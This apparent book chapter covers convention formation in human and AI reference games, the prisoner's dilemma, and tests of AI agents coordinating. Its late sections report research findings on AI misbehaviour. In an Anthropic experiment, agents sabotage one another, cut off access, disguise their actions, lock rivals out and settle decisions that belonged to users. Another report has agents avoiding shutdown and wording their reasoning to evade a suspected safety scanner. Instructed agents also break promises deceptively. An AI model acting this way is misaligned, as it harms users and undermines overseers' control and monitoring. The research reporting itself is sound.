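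The first round took 249 seconds on average, the tenth 95 and the twentieth 48, so most of the gain came early, as with the tangrams. One pair shortened its long description of three people looking at charts on computers to "PowerPoint", while other pairs called the same photograph "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". Another pair named a picture "Uday Rao", after a professor of theirs who looked like a man in it.

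Then one firm took over another, and a manager from the acquiring firm described the photographs aloud to both a former partner and a newcomer from the other firm. The average time rose from 48 seconds to 130. In all 11 mergers, the first five rounds after the takeover were slower than the last five before it. In the first round after the takeover, newcomers took 146 seconds. The managers' former partners also slowed down, to 114, because they had to sit through explanations they didn't need. Groups of three that had started out together were as fast as pairs, so the slowdown wasn't due to group size.

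The newcomers had already seen the photographs many times and knew how the task worked, and they kept about half of the time they had saved through practice. The merged firms also relearned quickly, taking about 80 seconds by the fourth round. They averaged 61 seconds in the last five rounds, compared with 52 just before the merger. Because a merged firm used only three of the four original workers, Weber and Camerer calculate that it was more efficient than the separate firms from the sixth round on.

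Before the merger, participants saw the full records of both firms and forecast how long the merged firm would take over its ten rounds. They forecast 69 seconds on average, but the actual figure was 86, and 33 of the 43 forecasts were too low. All the participants had worked through the slow early rounds themselves no more than about an hour earlier, yet they still expected the other firm's employee to catch on sooner.

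When things went badly, participants partly blamed each other. In one merged firm, the manager kept telling the newcomer to look for the coffee mugs, while the newcomer, whose old firm had called the picture "cupboard in back", kept trying to confirm that there was a cupboard. On a nine-point scale of ability at the task, newcomers rated their former partner 6.7 on average and their new manager 4.8. Employees of the acquiring firm rated their manager 7.3 and the newcomer 6.2, even though they recognised that the newcomer's job was harder. The evidence for blame is weaker than the evidence for the slowdown. Managers rated newcomers lower than their old partners, but that difference could easily have been chance, and newcomers had rated their former partners before the merger, when everything was going well.

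People may judge the cost of a merger more accurately when they have to put a price on it. In Feiler and Camerer (2010), *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments*, participants first developed a shared code, then bid the extra payment they would want for joining a merged group. The two lowest bidders joined. The bids were fairly accurate on average, but the people who joined had bid too low, which Feiler and Camerer call an organisational winner's curse. Suppose joining costs everyone $5, and five people estimate the cost at $3, $4, $5, $6 and $7. Their average is right, but the two who join expected $3 and $4. Real firms choose their mergers in much the same way, so the mergers that happen may be those whose planners most underestimated the difficulty.

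In an unfinished draft, *Organizational codes in the lab* (Camerer and Weber, 2003), the same researchers report that groups with strong private codes did worse when they faced new situations. They also found that groups worked more efficiently when one person made up all the names than when members took turns, but the members were less satisfied. In a later game where each member could contribute to a common pot, groups that had taken turns contributed more.

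### People and AI agents as partners

Weber and Camerer's students had different codes but saw the photographs in roughly the same way. An AI model may not see a tangram as a person does. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by comparing pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 agents, and mixed pairs. Each pair described the same ten tangrams over five rounds, taking turns as director. The 109 human participants were not told whether their partner was a person or a model. The researchers measured accuracy, description length, and the word overlap between each description and the pair's previous description of the same figure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

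| Pair | Accuracy, first and last round | Words per description, first and last round | Wording shared with the previous description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81%, 93% | 20, 6 | Rose from about 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two GPT-5 agents | 56%, 99% | 58, 56 | Highest throughout, about twice the human figure by the end |
| One of each | 54%, about 70% | About 30 by the end | Rose from about 0.23 to 0.30 |

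The GPT-5 pairs started badly but jumped to 86% in the second round, so they had evidently learned something from the first, and by the end they did better than the human pairs. Unlike the human pairs, they hardly shortened their descriptions. Nothing in the game gave a model a reason to use fewer words, whereas people save time and effort by doing so.

In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that the model didn't adopt. In human pairs, 68% of descriptions were pure analogies, such as comparing a figure to an ice skater. In GPT-5 pairs, only 5% were pure analogies, and the rest relied mostly or partly on geometry. People also wrote longer messages to the model than to other people. When GPT-5 described figures for a human partner, it was no more likely to reuse wording that had worked than wording that had failed, though with a copy of itself it did favor wording that had worked.

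In a second experiment, with 142 people, Jones and colleagues tried to remove the difference in style by telling some of the GPT-5 agents to use analogies, keep their descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Mixed pairs with these agents wrote messages about as short as those of human pairs. They were slightly more accurate than the other mixed pairs, but they were still clearly less accurate and shared less wording than human pairs. People took the instructed agents for human 59% of the time. Two GPT-5 agents with the same instructions became both brief and accurate.

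So the model could form short, reliable labels with copies of itself, but did much less well with people. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need a similar way of seeing the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions. Colour-blind Ben had the same problem when he couldn't see why the red square stood out. The instructions may also have been poorly suited to human partners, since the researchers had refined them by watching pairs of GPT-5 agents. The researchers tested only one model, at a low reasoning setting, and a different model might see tangrams more as people do.

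### Shared words without a shared history

If two GPT-5 agents use the same words, they may have agreed on them, or they may both have been inclined to use them anyway. Wang and colleagues had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a tangram game and compared them with the 42 human pairs. To separate the two explanations, they then built artificial pairs by joining one pair's exchange about a figure to another pair's exchange about the same figure at about the same stage of the game. Both speakers in an artificial pair had experience with the figure but had not played together.

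Among real human pairs, about one turn in five contained wording the partners shared. This almost never happened in the artificial human pairs, so the shared wording must have come from the partners' history. The GPT-5 agents shared wording in 97.9% of cases with their real partners and in 98.2% with partners they had never met. They identified the right figure in 95% of rounds, though they failed more often as the game went on.

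The length of the agents' turns explains part of this result. They used about 59 words per turn, compared with about 7 for people, so two descriptions of the same figure were almost certain to overlap. The agents also had less opportunity to form pacts, because a session ended if an agent gave away the hidden tag that identified the right figure. As a result, they described each figure fewer than two times on average, compared with nearly four for people. But people had already begun to shorten their descriptions by the second mention, and the agents had barely done so.

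These results are compatible with the large improvement that Jones and colleagues saw. Two copies of a model may learn from their mistakes how best to describe a particular figure, and arrive at wording that would suit any other copy too. Such knowledge wouldn't be specific to the partner, so either agent could probably switch to another copy with little loss of accuracy. However, in a 2026 experiment by Zeng and colleagues, which Jones and colleagues discuss, pairs of AI agents became less accurate from round to round. One partner gave all the descriptions in that study, so the agents never learned how their partner would have described the pictures.

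### Training models to shorten their wording

If models use too many words because nothing discourages them from doing so, training can discourage it. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had models play simulated reference games with each other. Each time, the speaker produced four descriptions of the same picture, and the listener guessed the picture from each one. They then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that had worked over any that was longer or had failed.

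This method doesn't reward a model for reusing words or for being briefer than last time. But the speaker can see the earlier rounds, and once "kites on the beach" has worked, a shorter version is more likely to work too. With human listeners, the trained model shortened its descriptions of photographs by 41% over a game, while its success rate rose by about 15%. For tangrams, the descriptions became 29% shorter and the success rate rose by 27%. By the fourth time a picture came up, people also responded much faster than they had at first.

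The model had to be trained for both success and brevity. A model trained only for success made its messages 7% longer over the game, and one trained only for brevity did little better than chance with a simulated listener. These games were easier than the ones in which mixed pairs did badly, because each had only four pictures and the model wrote all the descriptions. The person only had to learn the model's wording, and the model never had to adopt a name the person proposed.

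Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, taught models from human examples instead. They searched 2,000 television scripts for places where a character mentioned something in full and later referred to it more briefly. They trained models to prefer the full form for the first mention and the brief form for later ones. A special marker indicated when the model was mentioning something again.

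Hua and colleagues tested the models in a game in which the speaker must describe an everyday object, such as a dustpan, without using its name. Gemma, an open model from Google, went from 42 characters per message to 31, and Meta's Llama went from 48 to 42. Both also became more accurate as the game went on. People ended at about 17 characters, excluding the third of participants who kept changing their wording, apparently because they thought the task required it. The scripts contained no reference games, so the models had learned a general habit of shortening repeated references. Knowing when a particular listener is ready for the short form is a separate skill, and Hua and colleagues leave it to future work to teach models to return to fuller descriptions when a listener seems confused.

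### How a name spreads through a population

Pairs can also produce a convention for a large group without anyone addressing the whole group. In a 2015 experiment, Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired people with random, anonymous partners and asked each pair to give an unfamiliar face the same name. Large networks settled on shared names this way. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a similar game with language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. Two agents at a time each picked a name from a list and scored points if the names matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent games and knew nothing about the wider population.

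Whole populations nevertheless came to use a single name. Each match makes both agents more likely to use that name with their next partners, so a name with a small lead tends to gain more. This process can magnify a bias. Some populations strongly favoured certain names even though a single agent with no history showed no preference among them, so testing agents one at a time would not have predicted this. A large enough minority of agents that always used a different name could overturn an established convention.

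These agents did well with something like complete pooling because they couldn't recognise their partners, and a name that worked with one was good evidence about the next. Complete pooling suits conventions such as which side of the road to drive on, but it works badly for pacts, because an agent that calls a picture "Uday Rao" with everyone will confuse anyone who hasn't met the professor. In Hawkins and colleagues' simulations, when agents with complete pooling changed partners, the two partners used matching words in 85% of cases, down from 99% before the change. Agents with partial pooling had no such drop.

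### What an agent loses when it forgets

Through past dealings, two partners develop short names for things, expectations about how the other tends to describe things, and a record of which interpretations have worked. Only the names are easy to write down. A newcomer who reads that "PowerPoint" means the third photograph can use the word at once, but doesn't know whether the manager would also use it for a new photograph with a chart in it. Even the partners may not know, since they have tested the word only on the pictures they have seen, so the clarity problem can remain after years of successful dealings.

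An agent that starts every task with no memory of earlier ones always works as if in the first round. Without memory of earlier rounds, the human pairs in Jones and colleagues' first experiment would have used about 20 words instead of 6 and been right 81% of the time instead of 93%. The GPT-5 pairs would have been right 56% of the time instead of 99%. Models may therefore lose more from forgetting than people do, at least where their first descriptions work badly.

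Remembering past exchanges helps an agent only if it treats them as evidence about what this partner will understand. The GPT-5 agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment could look back at everything they and their partner had said, but their messages stayed the same length throughout.

The most awkward case is when only one side forgets. The speakers in the 1992 experiment avoided mistakes because they knew they had a new listener. An AI agent that has lost its memory usually keeps the same name and manner, so its partner has no such warning. Suppose Ana has spent a week planning parties with an AI agent, and "the usual" has come to mean a lemon cake from the bakery by the station. On Monday the agent has no memory of that week, and she writes, "Order the usual for Friday." She would have explained the order to a new human assistant. The agent can still ask what she means, but if it orders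 the bakery's most popular cake instead, she won't discover the mistake until Friday.

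## How missing context makes a conflict look like hostility

Ana could easily forgive an agent that forgot what "the usual" meant and ordered the wrong cake. It is harder to forgive somebody who keeps undoing your work. Even in the merged laboratory firms, people partly blamed each other for delays that came from their different codes.

Suppose Ana is helping at a village fair, and an organiser asks her to set out the tables in the garden. When she comes back from lunch, the tables are in the hall. She guesses that another volunteer, whom she has never met, carried them in. He may have done it by mistake or to spoil her work, or another organiser may have told him to put the tables in the hall, which is what happened.

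### An explanation missing from the list

Say Ana starts with a probability of 0.90 that the volunteer has no reason to touch the tables, 0.09 that he has conflicting orders and 0.01 that he is malicious. With no reason to move them, he would still do so by mistake one time in ten. With orders or malice, he would move them nine times in ten. By Bayes' rule, the probability of malice after the first move is

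0.01 × 0.9 / (0.90 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.05

Now suppose Ana never considers conflicting orders as an explanation. She divides all the probability between mistakes and malice, in the same ratio as before. Each time she puts the tables back and finds them in the hall again, her beliefs move further from those she would hold if she had considered conflicting orders.

| Times the tables have moved | Belief in malice if she considers conflicting orders | Belief in malice if she doesn't |
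|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

Repeated moves soon rule out a mistake, but they can't distinguish orders from malice, because either would lead to the same moves. If Ana considers both explanations, the odds stay at nine to one in favour of orders however often the tables move. If she considers malice but not orders, she gives malice all the probability that belongs to orders. She then becomes nearly certain of a false explanation, even though she reasoned correctly from the ones she thought of.

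The right conclusion also depends on how likely each explanation was to begin with. In a place where sabotage was nine times as common as conflicting orders, Ana would be right to suspect sabotage.

She would learn more by leaving a note on the tables asking who moved them than by moving them a fifth time. Suppose a volunteer with orders would answer the note nine times in ten and a malicious one three times in ten. An answer would raise the odds that the volunteer had orders from 9:1 to 27:1, while silence would lower them to about 1.3:1. But if a malicious volunteer would invent a reason as readily as an honest one would give his real one, an answer wouldn't change the odds.

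Retaliation makes the evidence more misleading. If Ana locks the hall, a volunteer who still has his orders may wait until she leaves and climb in through a window. People with ordinary instructions seldom do that, so it looks like strong evidence of malice, but he would have used the door if she hadn't locked it.

### How one slip starts a feud

Two parties can also come into conflict because one makes a mistake, even if neither has conflicting orders. Game theorists study this with the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more points in any single round by defecting, so cooperation depends on future dealings, as it does in a relational contract.

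The best-known strategy is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod published in the early 1980s, but *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) found that its success depended on the tournament's design and the payoffs.

Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes each get 3 points in every round. Suppose Ana and Ben both play tit-for-tat, and Ben defects by accident in the second round.

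| Round | Ana | Ben | Payoffs (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects by accident | 0, 5 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |

The alternation continues until one player slips again, and each averages 2.5 per round in the meantime. If the player whose turn it is to retaliate cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the other player defects by accident, both then defect in every round and get 1 each, until another slip restarts the alternation.

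The long-run average follows from this. Suppose both players are equally likely to slip, independently of each other. A spell of cooperation always gives way to alternation, and so does a spell of mutual defection. Alternation leads to either one with equal probability. All the spells last equally long on average, since a slip ends each of them. So the players spend half their rounds alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting, and each averages

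½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

The error rate doesn't appear in this formula. If each player slips once in a hundred rounds, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds before the first slip. At one slip in a thousand, cooperation and the feuds both last about ten times as long. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) credits Per Molander with showing in 1985 that tit-for-tat breaks down at any error rate, however small.

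### Working out whether the other player meant it

Tit-for-tat responds to what the partner did, regardless of what the partner meant. Mahadew and Shock argue that many learning programs have the same flaw because they record only the players' moves. Like Ana, such a program is missing a possible explanation. It cannot represent the idea that its partner tried to cooperate but made a mistake, so it retaliates too much.

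Let p be the probability that Ben meant to cooperate, before Ana sees his move, and e the chance of a slip. If she sees him defect, the probability that he slipped is

p × e / (p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e))

With a slip rate e of 0.05 and p at 0.98, the probability that Ben slipped is 0.72, and Ana should probably excuse it. With p at 0.90, the probability is only 0.32. A slip is the more likely explanation only if p is greater than 1 − e, so the rarer slips are, the more Ana must have trusted Ben beforehand to excuse one.

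Mahadew and Shock built agents that make this kind of inference and had them play the game for 5,000 rounds. At a slip rate of 5%, two such agents cooperated more than a pair that treated every move as intentional. But between slip rates of 10% and 15%, their cooperation collapsed to about a quarter of rounds, and they scored less than the simpler pair.

The agents could still tell slips from hostility. Even at a slip rate of 15%, a rule of forgiving up to two defections in five rounds would have forgiven a cooperative partner 97% of the time and a hostile one only 3% of the time. But partners really were hostile more often at the higher slip rate. At 10%, an agent put the chance that its partner would intend to cooperate throughout the next five rounds at 0.61. At 15%, it was 0.26. Each agent had sometimes retaliated after slips, and the other had correctly read the retaliation as deliberate,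 so their suspicions had become true. Cooperation never collapsed in this way against a tit-for-tat player, whose rule stays the same whatever its partner believes.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the inferring agents, because Mahadew and Shock gave them the true slip rate, which the simpler agents could not use. Real partners usually have to estimate how often the other makes mistakes.

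### What forgiveness costs against an exploiter

A player can also recover from slips without working out anyone's intentions. *Generous tit-for-tat* cooperates after a defection with some fixed probability. If Ana and Ben each forgive one defection in four, a slip leads to three retaliations on average before one of them forgives. With a slip rate of 1%, they average about 2.96 points per round, compared with 2.25 under plain tit-for-tat.

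An exploiter gains from the same generosity. Someone who always defects gets 1 per round against tit-for-tat, but averages 2 against a player who forgives a quarter of the time, because they get 5 in the forgiven rounds. The forgiving player averages 0.75. Always defecting is still worse than mutual cooperation, which yields 3 per round. Defecting once and then cooperating is more tempting. It gains 2 immediately and risks losing 3 in the next round, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of forgiveness is above one third.

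Contrite tit-for-tat makes the player who defected by accident responsible for restoring cooperation. If Ben defects by accident, Ana defects once in return, Ben does not retaliate, and both then cooperate. Each gets 5 over the two rounds instead of 6. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a related strategy based on the previous three rounds, in which a player accepts punishment for their own mistakes and punishes the other player's mistakes once.

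| Strategy | Average with a copy of itself, 1% slips | Average against a player who always defects | What that player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generous, forgiving one in four | 2.96 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| Contrite | 2.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(The last two columns leave out the first round and any slips.)

*The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) points out that a defection that looks like an error may be deliberate. Contrition works well against this ploy because a player who fakes an error and then accepts the punishment scores 5 and then 0, which is less than the 6 points from two rounds of mutual cooperation.

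Contrition looks like the better strategy on these numbers, but it works only if the players agree on who made the mistake. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) notes that contrition relies on public information about each player's standing. Suppose Ben cooperates and Ana mistakenly sees a defection. She thinks her retaliation is justified, while he thinks it is unprovoked. Neither believes they did anything wrong, so neither makes amends, and the feud starts as it would between two tit-for-tat players. A generous player loses more to an exploiter, but generosity still works when the players remember events differently.

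### Explanations and alibis

Players who can talk can say which of them slipped. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested this with copies of Gemma 3, a small open model, playing 30 rounds with the same payoffs and a 10% slip rate. In one game without communication, an agent defected in the sixth round to "probe the opponent's strategy". The two then retaliated out of step. By the twentieth round, each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end.

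In a game with messages, two agents also began defecting against each other. One wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and in the next round they did. Across games between agents with no special instructions, the chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 0.09 without messages to 0.22 with them, though most mutual defections still led to more defection.

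Agents instructed to deceive used the same messages to cover for not cooperating. They broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, while ordinary agents broke about 1%. The deceivers gained little from this in the two-player game, because a partner could stop cooperating with them. They gained much more in a game where four agents shared a supply of apples that ran out unless some of them gave up their own harvest to clean. One deceiver playing with three agents instructed to be benevolent earned 7.13 per round with messages and 3.76 without. It promised to clean and then harvested, and the others couldn't exclude it from the benefits of their cleaning. So an explanation is good evidence about a stranger only if the stranger would lose something by lying.

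### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's August 2026 study, the source of the clashing branch names, put AI agents in a position much like that of the two volunteers. Three copies of the same model each worked on a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer. A fourth machine held a program written in Python. One agent had orders to rewrite it in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. The researchers didn't tell any agent about the other two. They ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

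The shared program could run in only one of the three languages, so each agent kept hitting obstacles that its instructions didn't explain. All the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They stopped each other's programs, cut off each other's access and disguised what they were doing, and the sabotage grew more aggressive over time.

The first assumption was false, but the agents' actions soon made it look true. An agent that finds a disguised program shutting down its work has much better evidence of hostility than one that finds its work replaced. Because all three agents were copies of one model, they were also likely to make the same mistake.

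Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. Either one agent locked the others out by force, all but one gave up, all the agents agreed on a way to stop (a truce), or the conflict was still unsettled after four hours. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or remained unsettled. Anthropic attributes this to the models repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

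The agents that made peace had usually recognised that the others were following conflicting orders. In many of these episodes, they left written apologies, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself.

### What knowing the other's orders leaves unsettled

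If Ana learns that the other volunteer was told to put the tables in the hall, she will stop thinking he is malicious. The tables still can't be in both places. The two of them could toss a coin, but where the tables go isn't theirs to decide, and one of the organisers would find them in the wrong place.

Several groups of Mythos 5 agents agreed to write a version in each language, compare how well the versions performed and keep the best. In one group, the agent told to use Rust proposed a measurable test that it expected Rust to win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gracefully gave up the tasks their users had set them. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, objects that the agents made a decision that belonged to the users. A truce in which the agents stop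 and ask a human leaves that decision with the users. Anthropic's figure of 98% counts both kinds of truce.

In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, the fighting came first, and one agent locked the others out before undoing the lockout and making peace. When Mythos Preview considered cutting off its rivals, it weighed the possible harm to "real colleagues" against an endless struggle over the program. So an agent can think of the others as colleagues and still see a reason to use force. If it knows the others have firm orders, it also knows they won't give up on their own. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner.

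It is hard to say how much recognising the conflicting orders helped end the fighting, because the agents that recognised them did so by themselves, and whatever led them to do so may also have made them readier to stop. Researchers could test this by telling half the groups about all three sets of orders at the start and seeing whether those groups fight less. The existing data are too weak to support even a guess about the result, but an early explanation should at least prevent agents from sabotaging others because they wrongly believe they are being sabotaged.

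The experiment is also little evidence of how often such conflicts happen. Anthropic says behaviour in real use inspired the experiment, but the researchers chose the contradictory tasks, and the commentary points out that they also gave the agents full control of the shared machine. Agents without that control could have held the same false beliefs and done much less damage.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's testing, describes agents that were supposed to solve mathematics problems independently. A fault in the setup sometimes started several of them in the same folder, with shared files and a shared limit on their use of a service. Many of them shut down the others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly concluded that an automatic safeguard was scanning their reasoning for forbidden keywords, and chose their words to get past it. The interference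 was coming from other agents with the same problem. Anthropic found this in a single instance among a very large amount of monitored work. Unlike the three programmers, these agents had no conflicting orders, and giving them separate folders and limits would have removed the cause of the conflict.

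## What tests of AI agents working together have found

AI agents that share a goal can still do worse together than one of them would alone. Researchers have tested this by giving each agent only part of the information needed to solve a problem, so that the agents have to pool what they know, and by assigning them separate parts of a task that have to fit together.

### Puzzles split between two agents

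In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 32 kinds of puzzle that one agent can usually solve alone. Each agent saw only part of the puzzle, which was not enough to solve it. In one maze, for example, each agent saw about half of the squares. The agents, two copies of the same model, exchanged messages until one declared that they had finished or they reached 50 exchanges. A program scored their answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

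The *collaboration tax* is what a model loses by working as a pair:

tax = (score of one agent that sees the whole puzzle) − (score of two agents that each see part of it)

Sun and colleagues also gave one agent both partial views, to check whether combining them was too hard even for a single agent. The table shows average scores across eleven models.

| Kind of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each | Tax |
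|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as finding a route | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Relational, such as tracing ancestors | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Constraints, such as scheduling meetings | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.13 |

One agent given both partial views did nearly as well as one given the whole puzzle. On each kind of puzzle, at least 80% of the loss in performance arose only when two agents had to combine the views by exchanging messages.

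All eleven models lost the largest share of their score on spatial puzzles and the smallest on constraint puzzles. The scoring may explain part of this, because a route usually earned credit only up to its first invalid step. A route with an early mistake therefore lost nearly all its credit, while one wrong entry in a logic puzzle did not affect the credit for the other entries.

The eleven models were five from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. The weakest models scored about half as much in pairs as alone. GPT-5 scored 0.99 alone and 0.93 with a copy of itself, while Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone on the constraint puzzles. Today's leading models are stronger than any of these and would probably lose little by working in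 pairs on puzzles this easy.

A strong partner can make up for much of a weak agent's poor performance. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35, while GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 together scored 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which agent spoke first. Both scores are closer to what two copies of GPT-5 scored than to 0.35, but GPT-5 would still have done better alone.

### Where the conversations go wrong

In one of the spatial puzzles, two copies of Sonnet 4.5 had to find a way through a seven-by-seven grid of streets. Only the second agent could see the walls. It listed them for its partner but swapped the row and column numbers, so a wall at (3,1) was listed at (1,3). The first agent corrected some other coordinates, but it had no walls on its own map to compare with the list. It checked the proposed route step by step against the misplaced walls and accepted it.

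Sun and colleagues class this as a claim without a basis, because neither map had walls where the agent put them. But the list would have been correct if the column came first in each pair. The agent seems more likely to have used an unstated convention for what "(3,1)" means than to have invented the walls.

Other pairs failed because neither agent asked a question. Two copies of GPT-4o mini, each with six clues to a logic puzzle, took turns announcing clues but never asked for one, and got 1 of 12 details right. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first step through a maze and then stopped, without combining their maps. In another maze, a DeepSeek agent wrote out a combined map that showed a wall at one square. In the same message, it described that square as open, proposed a route through it and declared the puzzle finished, so its partner had no chance to recheck the answer.

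Two-thirds of the failed conversations had at least two of these four faults: claims without a basis, questions not asked, views not combined and answers not rechecked. About 13% had none of them. Sun and colleagues derived these faults by grouping hundreds of descriptions of failures according to Clark and Brennan's account of grounding. The faults closely match the steps of grounding partly because of this grouping, so the match is not independent support for that account.

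Sun and colleagues got better evidence by trying to repair the faults. They added four instructions to the agents' prompts, telling each agent to give a source for every fact, ask its partner a specific question in its second message, write down the facts from both views before proposing an answer, and recompute an answer before accepting it. Together the instructions closed about 38% of the gap between pairs and single agents (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%). They closed 53% of the gap on constraint puzzles, 41% on relational puzzles and 27% on spatial puzzles.

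Which instruction mattered most depended on the kind of puzzle. Removing the one about recomputing cut the improvement on spatial puzzles from 27% to 2%. Removing the one about sources eliminated the improvement on relational puzzles, though that estimate is rough. With the instructions, agents wrote more in each turn but took 16 turns on average instead of 18, so they did not succeed just by talking for longer. How much the instructions helped is less clear, since the average score rose by 0.08 in the main analysis but by 0.04 in the tally these lengths come from.

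### Facts that only one agent holds

Sun and colleagues told their agents that each had only part of the puzzle, but in many group decisions nobody knows which facts the others lack. Psychologists have studied such decisions since 1985 with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which the facts everyone has favour the wrong choice, while the facts that favour the right one are divided among the members.

Suppose four agents must hire one of two candidates. All four know the same three good things about Xavier. There are four good things about Yvonne, but each agent knows a different one. Every agent therefore starts with three points for Xavier and one for Yvonne, though Yvonne would win four to three if they combined what they know.

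Talking may not be enough to correct this. If each agent mentions its private fact half the time, an agent will hear an average of 1.5 of the other three facts. With its own, that makes 2.5 points for Yvonne, fewer than Xavier's 3. The average would favour Yvonne only if the agents mentioned their private facts more than two-thirds of the time.

People have the same difficulty. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 meta-analysis found that groups discussed shared facts much more than private ones and were significantly less likely to choose correctly than groups whose members all had the full information.

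Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four copies of the same Claude model, with 400 decisions per model on matters such as hiring, investments and property. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random between the two options. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the agents understood the facts well enough, and the weaker groups mostly followed the facts their members shared. The scores don't show whether agents withheld their private facts or mentioned them and then gave way to the majority.

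Telling agents to put more trust in a lone dissenter could make them easier to fool. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to make decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar by comparing them, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable. When the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can learn to take a dissenter seriously without believing everyone.

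### Two programmers and one program

When agents split the work, each can finish its own part and the parts may still not fit together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 tasks based on real open-source software. Each task asks for two new features that are compatible but affect the same region of the program. Two agents each received one feature to add and a separate copy of the program. They could message each other at any time but couldn't see each other's changes. The experimenters then merged the two versions and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, they also had one agent add both features.

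| Model | One agent writes both features | Two agents write one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

In the version of the study for an October 2026 conference, Khatua and colleagues add that the best models failed about half the time even on tasks where each agent could write its own feature alone. Pairs of human programmers solved nine in ten tasks under the same restrictions.

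The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages but did no better than agents that couldn't send any. GPT-5 pairs succeeded 27.9% of the time either way. Messages did reduce *merge conflicts*, which occur when two agents change the same lines and the computer can't tell which version to keep. When the experimenters used only the ordinary merging method, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. This advantage disappeared when the experimenters applied two further methods, because these repaired most of the conflicts that messages would have prevented.

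Early, specific messages worked best. Agents ran into merge conflicts in 29% of cases when they sent a plan in their first turn, compared with 52% when they didn't. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and asked fewer questions for each plan they sent. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, by contrast, successful pairs asked more questions. The difference is probably due to the tasks. An agent with half a maze needs facts that only its partner has, whereas a coding agent with complete instructions mainly needs to tell its partner what it is about to do, and having to ask a question may mean that something has already gone wrong.

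Agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one task, two agents had to extend a function that groups items, such as users by city. One was adding an option for whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities, and the other an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines to edit. The first agent wrote that its option should be off unless the user turned it on, to match a related function. The second reported that the same option was on by default. Neither noticed the difference, and the task failed. Khatua and colleagues point out that one message giving the exact setting would have prevented this.

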